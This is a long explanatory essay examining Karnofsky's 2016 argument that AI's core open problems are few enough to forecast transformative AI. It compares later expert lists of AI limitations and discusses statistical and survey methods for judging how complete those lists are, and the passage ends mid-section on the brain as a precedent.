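# Are the open problems of AI few enough to forecast, and what could suddenly slow progress?

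## The 2016 argument and the question it raises

A core open problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is a kind of learning or reasoning that people manage, AI systems do not yet manage well, and very capable AI seems to need. If only a few such problems remain, their number might help forecast when very capable AI could arrive. Karnofsky (2016) made a careful version of this argument in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Holden Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and was explaining the background to its plan to prioritise the risks of advanced AI. He found it easy to imagine, "though far from certain", that progress on a small number of core problems would bring AI to human level or beyond in a large number of fields. Partly for that reason, he gave at least a 10% chance to what he called transformative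 AI within 20 years. He also thought one problem, unsupervised learning, might prove hard enough to slow the field dramatically.

Karnofsky defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. That leaves a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in any of three ways. First, AI systems could, unaided, do everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology that then drives such a change. Second, they could do the work that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or earned over half of its wages, at about the cost of hiring people. Third, an application of AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of such a change.

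The term is deliberately looser than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. A system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might transform the world even if it lacked many other human abilities. Some abilities that people have and machines lack may therefore not belong in a count of open problems.

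### Machine learning in outline

Most of the AI that Karnofsky had in mind is machine learning. The programmer writes a model, which is a calculation with many adjustable values called parameters, and a procedure that sets those values from examples, instead of writing out the rules for a task. Running that procedure is called training. To train a model to name what is in a photograph, for example, the computer feeds in a photograph, compares the model's answer with the right one, works out for each parameter whether a slightly higher or lower value would have brought the answer closer, and slightly adjusts the parameters accordingly. It repeats this for a very large collection of photographs. If training goes well, the model also gets photographs right that were not in the collection.

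Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before it, so early layers can respond to edges and patches of colour and later ones to wheels or faces. Karnofsky described deep learning as a fairly simple and general way of fitting extremely complex models to data, and noted that it had benefited greatly from faster hardware.

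In the photograph example, somebody must first record what each picture shows. Pictures with these answers attached are called labelled data, and labelling them usually takes human work. Unsupervised learning is learning from data that no human has labelled.

Scaling means improving AI by using more computation, data and parameters while leaving the method largely unchanged. A breakthrough is a new method that brings large gains on many tasks.

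Karnofsky's example of a breakthrough was deep learning. In the ImageNet contest, where a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. The rate usually fell by around 3 percentage points a year, but in 2012, with an advance in training deep networks, it fell by 9.4. Deep learning was also largely responsible for rapid improvement in speech recognition, and it played a major part in AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in March 2016.

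Karnofsky qualifies these results in his footnotes, which appear in full in a copy titled *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He notes that image classifiers did badly on pictures very different from the ImageNet photographs. He also points out that a system known for playing many Atari video games was a separately trained copy for each game, so the same method worked on many tasks but no single trained system could do them all.

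The whole argument depends on how widely one method can be applied. Karnofsky distinguished the things people do, such as studying physics or writing a memo, from the underlying algorithms. Many people he spoke with assumed that each activity needs its own algorithm, so AI research would need a very large number of specialised insights. Others suspected that the brain reuses a small set of algorithms with slight changes, so a few general methods might bring rapid progress almost everywhere. He thought that neither neuroscience nor AI research could settle which view was right in 2016. Most earlier progress in AI had looked specialised, but deep learning was evidence for the second view.

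### How the list came about

Karnofsky relied on three technical advisors, all friends he had met through the charity evaluator GiveWell and the effective altruism movement. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah worked at Google Brain, a deep learning group, and both later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Jacob Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford. Over several months, the three wrote a document summarising the core open problems and discussed research paths that could conceivably lead to progress on them. Open Philanthropy then held a meeting at its offices with them and three other early-career researchers from universities and industry, and all six continued to refine the document together.

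The list of core problems was not public when Karnofsky wrote. He hoped the six researchers would release it but left the decision to them, and they seem never to have done so. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* reviews the year's work on AI without mentioning the list, and Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* includes the 2016 post but no such list. This is weak evidence, since the researchers could have published it elsewhere or under another title.

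Two other texts are easy to mistake for the missing document. Open Philanthropy published notes of an earlier conversation with the same three advisors, about areas of machine learning research, its applications and the goals that industry and other funders neglected. In June 2016, Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which lists problems in preventing accidents with AI. Solving them would make AI systems safer but would not show how close those systems were to human ability.

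Open Philanthropy based its later forecasts instead on estimates of how much computation a human brain performs and on how long other technologies had taken to arrive. The best known of these forecasts, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, treats computation as the key bottleneck, according to a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI. Computation has the advantage that anyone can measure it.

### The argument step by step

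Karnofsky did not number his premises, but they come apart cleanly:

1. Researchers can list the core open problems of AI, at least roughly.
2. The list is not clearly long.
3. Many of the problems may have overlapping solutions, meaning that one method settles several problems that the list counts separately. Further work on deep learning may settle many of them, and perhaps one to three more breakthroughs of the same generality would suffice for transformative AI.
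4. No problem on the list clearly requires a large number of major breakthroughs, decades of trial and error, or further direct study of the human brain.
5. Hence the chance of transformative AI within 20 years is at least 10%.

Almost every premise contains a negative or a "may". Together they remove reasons for thinking that transformative AI must be far off, but they don't imply a specific probability. The 10% came mainly from the subjective estimates of the people working on the document, which together pointed to 10% or more. Survey results were consistent with this figure. In a survey published in 2014, Müller and Bostrom asked leading researchers for the year by which they saw a 10% chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024. Karnofsky gave surveys little weight because he believed that most respondents answered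 without much thought.

Still, the count affected his estimate. He wrote that he could have assigned a much lower probability if the list had looked larger and more diverse, or if the advisors had offered different odds.

He called "at least 10%" moderately robust, but was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would produce an estimate of at least 1%. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky added that transformative AI was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away". Daniel Dewey, who ran the funder's AI programme, tied the forecast to a calendar year in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017). He put the chance at greater than 10% by 2036 and said that it still looked real.

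People still argue about whether this was a good forecast. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a post by a long-standing writer on AI risk, counts public concessions of "10% by 2036" as part of the harm the funder did. He compares them to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will go down as early as next week. A commenter replying to him called the part of the 2016 post about core problems "pretty prescient". The figure can't be used to settle the disagreement, because "at least 10%" is a lower bound that fits both an early and a late arrival.

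### The exception, and the comparison with meat

Karnofsky allowed that some outstanding problems could turn out to be very difficult, and unsupervised learning was the one he named. Failure there might lead to a dramatic slowdown, a large and lasting fall in the rate at which the best systems gain ability, and he thought it could come in the near future. He did not think anyone should confidently expect it. The worry is easy to reconstruct. The successes in image recognition depended on labelled examples, people learn a great deal about the world without any, and nobody can label everything. (Researchers did find a way to learn from unlabelled data at scale, which is a story of its own.)

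The exception affects more than one item on the list. If transformative AI needs every listed problem solved, it can't arrive until the hardest one is solved, however short the list is and however quickly the others are solved.

Karnofsky could name no series of slow steps in AI comparable to those in growing meat from stem cells. He wrote that several of the challenging steps in that field can be identified in advance, and that some will clearly cause delays because they require long experiments and regulatory approval. He put the chance that such meat would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less, excluding cases where AI itself drives the advance. He gave equally low odds to a pill or protein that works against a broad range of cancers as well as the leukaemia drug Gleevec works against its target.

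The contrast is informative, but less than it looks. People who grow meat can name the slow steps because they know roughly what the finished process has to do. If nobody can name the slow steps in building a very capable AI, there may be none, or nobody may know enough about how to build one to see them. Karnofsky took the failure to name obstacles as some evidence that there are none. How strong that evidence is depends on how well the six researchers understood what they were listing.

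### What Karnofsky himself doubted

He raised that difficulty himself, writing that it was "highly possible" that the participants had not thought of many core problems. The participants were also not a representative sample of the field. The three advisors were junior researchers and his friends, and he acknowledged the risk of relying on them too heavily. In the companion post, Karnofsky also worried about an "echo chamber" in which close advisors and the effective altruism community reinforced one another's views.

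Karnofsky sought outside criticism. By the time of the companion post, Open Philanthropy had requested 35 conversations with AI researchers it did not already know well and had held 25, about three quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior people at private laboratories. It made a special effort to reach sceptics, but a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. Karnofsky reported that he saw few signs from researchers that his conclusions were clearly unreasonable. This is much weaker than agreement that the core problems are few, and the conversations were confidential and often short.

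His most serious caveat was that outsiders would struggle to check some of his claims, which he sorted by how well an outsider could verify them. Readers could look up the surveys and the trends in computing power for themselves, but they could not check his claims about the core open problems this way. He thought publishing the list of problems would help only a little, since readers would still have to judge whether the problems were well chosen, how promising the research paths were and how much would follow from a solution. The only remedy he could think of was for readers to become experts or build up trust with experts themselves. The premises that distinguish his argument from a survey of opinion therefore have the least public support.

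### Few, tractable, datable

It is easy to conflate three claims in an argument of this sort. The first is that the remaining problems are few. The second is that they are tractable, meaning that people will make progress on them with methods they have or can foresee. The third is that their solution is datable, meaning that someone can predict, within a useful margin, when it will come.

Suppose a locksmith has to open every lock in a warehouse. There may be only one lock, but of a make that nobody has ever opened, so the locksmith has no method and can't say when it will open. There may instead be hundreds of ordinary locks that can all be picked with patience, but the locksmith keeps finding more and can't tell when the work will end. Or there may be a thousand time locks that no tool can force, but the locksmith knows when they will open because they are all set to release on 1 March.

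Karnofsky's second and third premises are about how few the open problems are. His fourth is about tractability, and it is weak because it says only that no problem clearly required decades of work. None of his premises is directly about dates. His conclusion does mention 20 years, but it is modest, giving at least a one-in-ten chance over that period and allowing that a century or more is still plausible. His premises can support that conclusion if the list of problems is close to complete and the solutions really do overlap. To name a likely year, a forecaster would also need to know how long problems of this kind take to solve, and the 2016 argument offers only the advisors' own estimates of that.

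## What researchers name as open problems, and how complete the lists are

Karnofsky's first two premises were that researchers can list the core open problems of AI and that the list is not clearly long. He relied on a document that outsiders never saw, but other researchers have since published their own lists, which range from five to forty items. Much of that variation comes from how finely the researchers divide the problems, and none of them can show that their list is complete.

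### Forty limitations and five disagreements

Lists of this kind are older than Karnofsky's argument. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell drew one up in 2006, and Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published a much more detailed one in 2021. It is based on interviews about the limits of deep learning that she held with 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020, for 30 to 60 minutes each. She asked them to judge deep learning against "high-level machine intelligence", which she defined as AI that performs like an average adult on tests of the mental abilities that economically relevant tasks require. Eight of the experts specialised in machine learning, seven in other parts of computer science, and the other ten were philosophers, psychologists, mathematicians, computational neuroscientists and an engineer. Cremer picked them for the variety of their arguments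 and did not try to measure how common each view was.

Together they named 40 limitations, which varied widely in size and kind. One was deep learning's trouble building and taking apart sentences according to grammatical rules. Another was its weakness against adversarial attacks, in which someone slightly alters an input to make the model get it wrong. A third was the lack of conscious perception. Cremer kept each expert's own wording, even where two terms might refer to one problem. She called the set a temporary best estimate and said the true number could be larger, because some limitations were still unknown, or much smaller, because some overlap.

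Her interviewees reasoned much as Karnofsky had. Their views on deep learning depended on how many limitations they thought it had and how difficult they thought those were. The optimists stressed how much progress had come from more data and computation, and found it plausible that researchers already had all the foundational insights. The pessimists thought that essential insights were missing and that earlier successes were a weak guide to future progress, since researchers might already have solved the easier problems. One of them called the belief that progress would continue "blind faith unsupported by facts".

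Cremer then looked for issues that both camps used to support opposite conclusions, and found five:

- Abstraction: do neural networks form abstract concepts effectively?
- Generalisation: is their ability to handle examples they were not trained on a good reason for optimism?
- Explanatory models: can deep learning build compact models of what causes what, and does intelligence need them?
- Emergence of planning: will a complex enough training environment lead a system to plan far ahead and at several levels of detail?
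- Intervention: does a system have to learn by acting in a complex, real environment, and can deep learning support that?

Some of these problems involve both what current systems lack and what intelligence requires. Two experts can agree that current systems lack causal models but disagree about whether to list causal models as an open problem, because one thinks a very capable AI could do without them. More experiments on today's systems won't settle that disagreement.

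### Which limitations have yielded

The interviews ended shortly before OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that made the case for scaling widely known. Grammar is no longer an open problem. Cremer's interview guide also asked why nobody could yet automate writing the discussion sections of scientific papers, which language models now draft easily, though not always well. One optimist had proposed training models on code from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, which turned out to be an excellent idea. A pessimist's complaint that deep learning works only where labelled data are plentiful now looks wrong.

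The broader items are harder to score. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual review of the field, reports mixed results for 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Habilidades da IA aceleram, mais a confiança do público cai* (2026), the success rate of AI agents on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, rose from 20% to 77.3% in about a year. The index still lists multi-step planning, learning from video and household chores among the things AI does poorly. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that models now beat human baselines on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics, but that a leading model reads an analogue clock correctly only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

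The narrow limitations are being solved one by one, while planning, causal understanding and generalisation remain on the list despite much progress on them. Counting the items misses most of that progress. "Planning" was one item in 2020 and is still one item now, although the plans that 2026 systems fail at are much longer than those that 2020 systems failed at.

### What the AAAI survey measured

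The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, surveyed a larger group of researchers. For its report (AAAI, 2025), 24 experienced researchers wrote chapters on 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and the society invited its wider community to answer questions on the same topics. It received 475 responses. About 67% of respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment. About 20% were students, and 53% were in North America.

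The result that drew attention was that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Fortune (2025) presented this as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up large language models. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, also tied the result to language models. The survey question was broader, since "current AI approaches" covers everything the field was doing, not just language models.

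The answer also shows only that the 76% think at least one open problem remains, not that they think many do. A researcher who expects one more breakthrough next year, and AGI soon after, should answer "very unlikely", and so should one who thinks the field needs fifty breakthroughs and a century. Karnofsky himself allowed for one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning.

The figure may also not describe all respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body). The chapter on embodied AI includes a caution about this self-selection. If the questions on AGI worked the same way, 76% is a share of the respondents interested enough in AGI to answer, who may number far fewer than 475.

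What counts as "current" also changes. During the months of the AAAI study, companies were starting to release reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in steps before they answer. One researcher might count these as a scaled-up version of the current approach and another as the new idea that was missing, so the two could tick different boxes while expecting the same future.

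Among respondents, 61.8% estimated that a system would need to be at least 50% symbolic to reason at human level, which suggests that many thought a symbolic component was missing. Symbolic AI, an older tradition than deep learning, uses explicit rules and logic that a person can read. It is unclear what "50% symbolic" would mean in practice, but the answer implies that these respondents thought more than engineering remained.

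The Decoder reports that the panel identified gaps in long-term planning, continual learning, structured memory of past episodes, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring lasting knowledge and skills after deployment without losing what was learned before. The chapter on embodied AI is more optimistic, saying that researchers may already have "some (or most?) of the building blocks" for a machine with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, and that there is no known intrinsic obstacle so far.

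### The shorter lists of 2025 and 2026

In a January 2025 interview, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, listed reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory as missing from AI systems. Hierarchical planning means breaking a task into smaller tasks, and those into smaller ones still. Making a sandwich, for example, includes fetching the bread, which includes walking to the kitchen. Hassabis also said that systems were inconsistent, strong in some things and surprisingly weak in others. He wanted a system that could invent its own scientific hypotheses, and compared this to inventing Go rather than just playing it at the level of a world champion. He has since also mentioned continual learning and world models, which are internal models of how the physical world behaves. In the January interview, he said AGI was "probably three to five years away".

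Yarrow Bouchard, a writer who doubts that AGI is near, lists six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Learning from video is hard because video has no natural equivalent of the word. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word, but there are far too many possible combinations of pixels in the next frame of a video to do the same. Bouchard illustrates the data efficiency problem with AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II. It learned from 971,000 games between people, or over 18 years of continuous play at ten minutes a game, and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years.

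Large language models have become more reliable and better at planning, as the Terminal-Bench scores suggest, even if they are not at human level in either. Bouchard's further claim that they have made no progress on any of the six is therefore too strong.

Hassabis and Bouchard name mostly the same open problems, including planning, continual learning and reliability. Yet Hassabis expected AGI within three to five years, while Bouchard thinks it very unlikely within five to ten and sees no way to tell whether it is 30 or 120 years away. They disagree about how hard the problems are, so a list of problems alone isn't enough to determine whose forecast is right.

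*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from psychology instead. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of cognition, weighting each equally. Psychologists developed that theory over a century by giving people many different tests and analysing which scores tend to rise and fall together.

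GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27% on this scale, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned all 10 points for reading and writing and all 10 for mathematics. It earned 7 for reasoning about unfamiliar problems, up from 0 for GPT-4, which also counts against the view that generalisation hasn't improved. Both models scored 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. These scores don't cover the stronger models that OpenAI and its rivals have released since. Hendrycks and colleagues name five barriers that remained: abstract reasoning, world models, memory for navigating a space, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and continual learning.

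Other researchers quickly objected to adding up the marks. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the result a flat checklist and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent, however high its other marks. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the ordinary average with ones that penalize weak spots. GPT-5's four marks within working memory, for example, are 100, 0, 25 and 50, which have an ordinary average of 43.8 but a geometric mean of 1.9. The geometric mean here is the fourth root of the marks' product, with a tiny number replacing the zero so that the result isn't zero. Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipated the objection and recommend reporting the full profile along with the total. The ordinary average is appropriate if each solved problem brings its own gain, but the geometric mean is better if a single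 unsolved problem undermines everything else.

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that reports every five years, published a broad 127-page assessment on 10 November 2026, written by a panel headed by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford (Infobae, *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial*, 2026). Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, reproduces its 12 main conclusions, and none of them lists abilities that AI still lacks. According to the conclusions, AI is already transforming mathematics and software development, both once thought to be beyond its reach, and few people predicted five years ago where AI would be today.

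The table shows which problems recur. It uses Cremer's five questions rather than her 40 limitations, and a dash means the problem isn't listed separately.

| Problem | Cremer's five questions | Hassabis | AAAI panel | Bouchard | Hendrycks and colleagues | AI Index 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding causes and the physical world | explanatory models | world models | causal reasoning, physical reality | learning from video | world models | learning from video |
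| Planning | emergence of planning | hierarchical planning | long-term planning | hierarchical planning | – | planning in several steps |
| Lasting memory and learning | – | long-term memory, continual learning | continual learning, episodic memory | continual learning | continual learning | – |
| Reliability | – | consistency | factuality | reliability | hallucinations | – |
| Abstraction and reasoning | abstraction | reasoning | correctness and depth of reasoning | – | abstract reasoning | – |
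| Acting in the world | intervention | – | real-world interaction | – | – | household tasks |
| Generalisation | generalisation | – | – | generalisation | – | – |
| Learning from few examples | – | – | – | data efficiency | – | – |
| New scientific ideas | – | inventing hypotheses | – | – | – | – |
| Memory for places and routes | – | – | – | – | spatial navigation | – |

Planning and some grasp of the physical world appear on almost every list, followed by memory, reliability and reasoning. This agreement counts in favour of Karnofsky's first premise, because the lists look independent and come from people with very different expectations, yet share a core of problems. But the row for the physical world is full only because it combines learning from video with world models, which someone else might count separately.

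The lists are also less independent than they look. Yoshua Bengio contributed to AAAI's chapter on AGI and is a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*. Wooldridge sat on the AAAI panel before he led the AI100 study. Researchers read the same papers and listen to the same interviews, so an item can spread from list to list because it is fashionable. Continual learning may well be as important as people now say, but its four mentions are weaker evidence of that than four independent ones would be.

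### One problem or ten

The limitations of current AI can be counted as 40 problems, five or one, depending on how an author groups them. Cremer's study reported 40 limitations and five underlying questions. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) then discussed her five questions under the first of its ten problems, the scientific and technological limitations of current AI. The same item comes first in *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, which the technologist James Manyika compiled for the research initiative AI2050 and last updated in June 2023. Manyika gives generalisability, causal reasoning, higher-level cognition, the generation of new knowledge and new computer architectures as examples of what the item covers. His other nine items deal with matters such as safety, jobs and international competition.

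Reasoning is a smaller example. Hassabis treats reasoning and hierarchical planning as two problems. Hendrycks and colleagues count planning as part of reasoning, along with deduction, induction, working out what other people think, and adapting to unstated rules. The AAAI chapter on reasoning raises eleven open questions, starting with what reasoning is. *A Definition of AGI* alone contains a list of ten abilities, a list of 47 narrower ones at the next level of the outline, and five barriers at the end.

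Psychology's Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is one candidate for the right way to divide the problems, but it groups abilities by how they vary among people, and machines vary differently. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for remembering new things, a profile that would be very rare in a person. The theory's groupings may therefore combine problems that are separate for an AI, or split up a problem that is really one.

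For forecasting, the most useful rule would be to count two problems as one whenever the same method solves both, but nobody can do that until the method exists. In 2016 a researcher could reasonably have listed translation, summarising and answering questions as three problems. It became clear that they were close to being one only when general language models arrived.

This weakens Karnofsky's second premise. "The list is not clearly long" is true of every short list above, but it could hardly be false, since anyone can shorten a list by using broader terms. A short list supports a forecast only if each item is also small enough to solve with about one breakthrough. "Continual learning" might need one clever idea, or it might be a whole research field with forty problems of its own.

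### Problems that appear when others are solved

A list of open problems can grow as researchers work through it, even if the way of dividing the problems stays fixed. In *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023), the software engineer Steve Newman argues that the full size of some tasks becomes clear only gradually, because people have to solve the early parts before they can see the later ones. His main example is the self-driving car. Its makers can't send it out among windblown rubbish until it can stay in its lane, and it won't cover enough miles to meet many fire engines until it can cope with the rubbish. Nobody he knew of had predicted that people would disable driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, or that one would drive into a construction site and stop in wet concrete.

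Newman describes a similar pattern in cancer research. Researchers first needed drugs that attack cancer cells. They then found that a drug that worked for one patient failed for another, and learned that cancer is many diseases. After that, they had to deal with tumours that mutate and become resistant to a drug. Treatments improved enormously, but the estimate of the remaining work kept rising. He thinks the same is true of human-level AI, where researchers find new problems almost as fast as they solve the known ones.

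Hallucination fits his account well. According to AAAI, factual errors before generative AI came from training systems on bad data. Once models could write fluently about anything, they could also make things up, and improving their accuracy is now arguably the largest area of AI research. Few people would have put this high on a list of open problems in 2016, because models could not yet write fluently. The ARC-AGI puzzles, which *A Definition of AGI* cites as a measure of abstract reasoning, have a similar history. The best systems now solve nearly all of the original set, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzles, has issued harder versions with new kinds of tasks.

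Discoveries can also shorten the list of what a task requires, as two of Newman's own examples show. People once assumed that a computer would have to master thinking before it could play chess, but searching through possible moves was enough. Newman expected an advanced biology exam to require substantial reasoning, but GPT-4 passed it with what he considers shallow reasoning and a vast store of knowledge. He fairly concludes that chess and biology exams are poor evidence of general intelligence. But Karnofsky was forecasting transformative AI, not AGI, so a shortcut that does the economic or scientific work would count toward his forecast even if it isn't general intelligence. Newman himself warns that, for this reason, AI may succeed at particular applications unexpectedly quickly.

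Newman's argument is therefore strongest against forecasts of AI that matches people at everything, and weaker against Karnofsky's. He also doesn't estimate how often new problems will appear. Self-driving cars were years late, but Waymo has since expanded its driverless taxi service to several American cities, so a long run of surprises can end. Newman shows that a list of open problems in a field like this one is likely to be incomplete, but not how incomplete.

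### Estimating what a list leaves out

Ecologists face a similar difficulty when they sample the butterflies in a forest and want to know how many species they have missed. The more species they have seen only once, the more they have probably missed. The statistician Anne Chao turned this into a formula in 1984, and the same formula can be used to estimate how many problems experts have left unnamed.

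Let f1 be the number of problems that exactly one expert named, and f2 the number that exactly two experts named. Chao's estimate of the number that nobody named is

f1² / (2 · f2).

Suppose 25 experts name 40 problems, of which 16 come from just one expert and 8 from exactly two. The estimated number of problems they missed is 16² / (2 · 8) = 16. The full list would then have about 56 problems, and the experts would have missed more than a quarter of it. Only the 25 and the 40 come from Cremer's study. She did not publish how many experts named each problem, so the 16 and the 8 are made up for illustration.

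The formula is less mysterious than it looks. Suppose there are S problems in all, and that each one comes up in λ interviews on average, purely by chance. By the standard formula for rare random events (the Poisson distribution), the expected numbers of problems are:

- never named: S · e^(−λ)
- named once: S · λ · e^(−λ)
- named twice: S · λ² · e^(−λ) / 2

If we square the number of problems named once and divide by double the number named twice, the λ² and one factor of S · e^(−λ) cancel. This leaves S · e^(−λ), the expected number of problems that nobody named.

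In reality, some problems come to mind much more easily than others. The estimate then tends to be too low, because researchers can name many obvious problems and still miss a few obscure ones. Ecologists therefore treat it as a lower bound. If Cremer's real figures resembled the invented ones, the right conclusion would be that at least about 16 problems are missing, with a wide margin of error.

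The margin is wide because f1 is squared and f2 is often small. With 20 problems named once and 4 named twice, the estimate jumps from 16 to 50. With 8 named once and 12 named twice, it drops below 3. The estimate also depends on how the problems are divided. Cremer noted that "representation" and "variable-binding" (keeping track of which property belongs to which thing) appear to overlap. If one expert had named each, and an editor merged them into a single problem named twice, f1 in the illustration would fall from 16 to 14 and f2 would rise from 8 to 9, lowering the estimate from 16 to about 11.

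Another weakness is that the formula assumes experts name problems independently. Cremer's interviewees mostly worked in London, Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco area, and she often chose people who already knew the debate about advanced AI. Experts who have read the same papers tend to name the same problems, so fewer problems are named only once and the list looks more complete than it is. Cremer partly offset this by choosing experts from several disciplines.

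The method's most serious limitation is that it can't detect blind spots that every expert shares. Similarly, an ecologist who sets traps only by day can't use the catch to estimate how many moth species fly only at night. If a problem becomes visible only after someone has built a more capable system, as Newman suggests, then no expert could have named it in 2020, and it doesn't affect f1 or f2. Interviewing 250 experts instead of 25 wouldn't help. The estimate covers only problems that somebody in the field could have named but happened not to, which makes it useful for judging Karnofsky's six researchers.

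### How a list changes the dates people give

Lists of problems also affect forecasts more directly, because people give different dates depending on how much detail they are shown. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. It randomly gives each respondent one of two descriptions of the arrival of very capable AI. Some estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that someone could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

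The researchers gave much later dates for machines doing every occupation than for machines doing every task, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. In the first survey, in 2016, 352 researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task within 45 years, but put the even chance for every occupation 122 years away. In the 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents, the dates were 2047 and 2116. Both were earlier than in the 2022 survey, which gave 2060 and 2164, but they were still 69 years apart.

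The gap is smaller at the early end. The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance of machines that could do every task by 2027 and of full automation of occupations by 2037. This comparison matters most for Karnofsky, who argued for at least a 10% chance rather than naming a likely year.

AI Impacts doesn't know what causes the difference, and some of it may reflect how people understand "task" and "occupation". But the questionnaires also differed in what came before the main question. Respondents who forecast occupations had just answered questions about specific ones, such as lorry driver and surgeon, and had named one that they expected to be among the last to be automated, so they had in effect already listed a few hard cases. The others were asked about "every task" without those earlier questions, and could easily answer without thinking of the difficult ones.

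If that is the reason, asking people to forecast open problems one by one should also produce later dates. This would be easy to test by asking one group of researchers when AGI will arrive, and asking another group the same question after they forecast when continual learning, hierarchical planning, world models and the other open problems will be solved. Karnofsky's advisors were closer to the second group, since they gave their odds after months of work on a list, and they still arrived at 10% or more.

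The choice of goal also changes the forecast dates, because it changes which problems belong on the list. *Forecasting Transformative AI (2019)*, a survey separate from the AI Impacts surveys, asked experts about five scenarios, from fairly narrow forms of transformative AI to ones closer to AGI. Experts gave the narrower scenarios the earliest dates, with the least uncertainty, as one would expect if a narrower goal requires solving fewer problems.

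The later, more detailed forecasts aren't necessarily better. Going through the problems one by one can remind forecasters of obstacles they would miss in a quick answer, but it can also lead them to allow separate time for each problem when a single method may be about to solve several together.

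## Whether one solution can settle several problems

Karnofsky's third premise was that one method may solve several of the listed problems, so a few more breakthroughs might be enough for transformative AI. If so, the number of methods needed matters more than the number of problems. He also gave this as a reason to distrust surveys, because if a few approaches turn out to be very general, averaging researchers' opinions gives no extra weight to the people working on them.

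### Counting methods instead of problems

Mathematicians call the relevant number a minimum set cover. Write down the problems, write down which of them each method solves, and look for the smallest group of methods that leaves no problem out. Here is an invented example, with six problems from the published lists and three imaginary methods:

| Problem | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
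| Planning | solves | – | – |
| Reasoning | solves | – | – |
| Reliability | solves | solves | – |
| World models | – | solves | solves |
| Data efficiency | – | solves | solves |
| Continual learning | – | – | solves |

Each method solves three of the six problems, so one method isn't enough. A and B together leave continual learning unsolved, and B and C leave planning and reasoning unsolved. A and C together solve all six, so two methods are enough and B is unnecessary, even though it solves as many problems as each of the others.

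If method C does not work for continual learning, the three methods still solve five of the six problems and overlap as much as before. But even combined, they leave continual learning unsolved, so someone has to invent a fourth method.

With a complete table of this size, anyone could in a minute find the smallest set of methods that covers every problem. Filling in the columns is harder, and some of them belong to methods nobody has thought of yet.

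The answer also depends on how broadly we describe a method. If "learning from data" counts as one method, the smallest set of methods that covers all the problems probably has only one member, but that doesn't help a forecaster. A reasonable rule is to count something as a method only if a competent team could build it from the description.

"The same method solves both" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to a shared method or to transfer. The separately trained copies of the Atari system shared only a method. With transfer, practice on one problem makes the same trained system better at another. A shared method saves researchers from having to invent another, while transfer also saves data and computation. Karnofsky's premise requires only shared methods, but much of the evidence people cite on either side is about transfer.

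### The brain as a precedent

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, processes information in the same basic way everywhere. The areas for sight, hearing and touch have a similar layered structure, and he suggested that they do different jobs mainly because they have different connections. Later experiments gave this some support. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, cells there came to respond to visual patterns.

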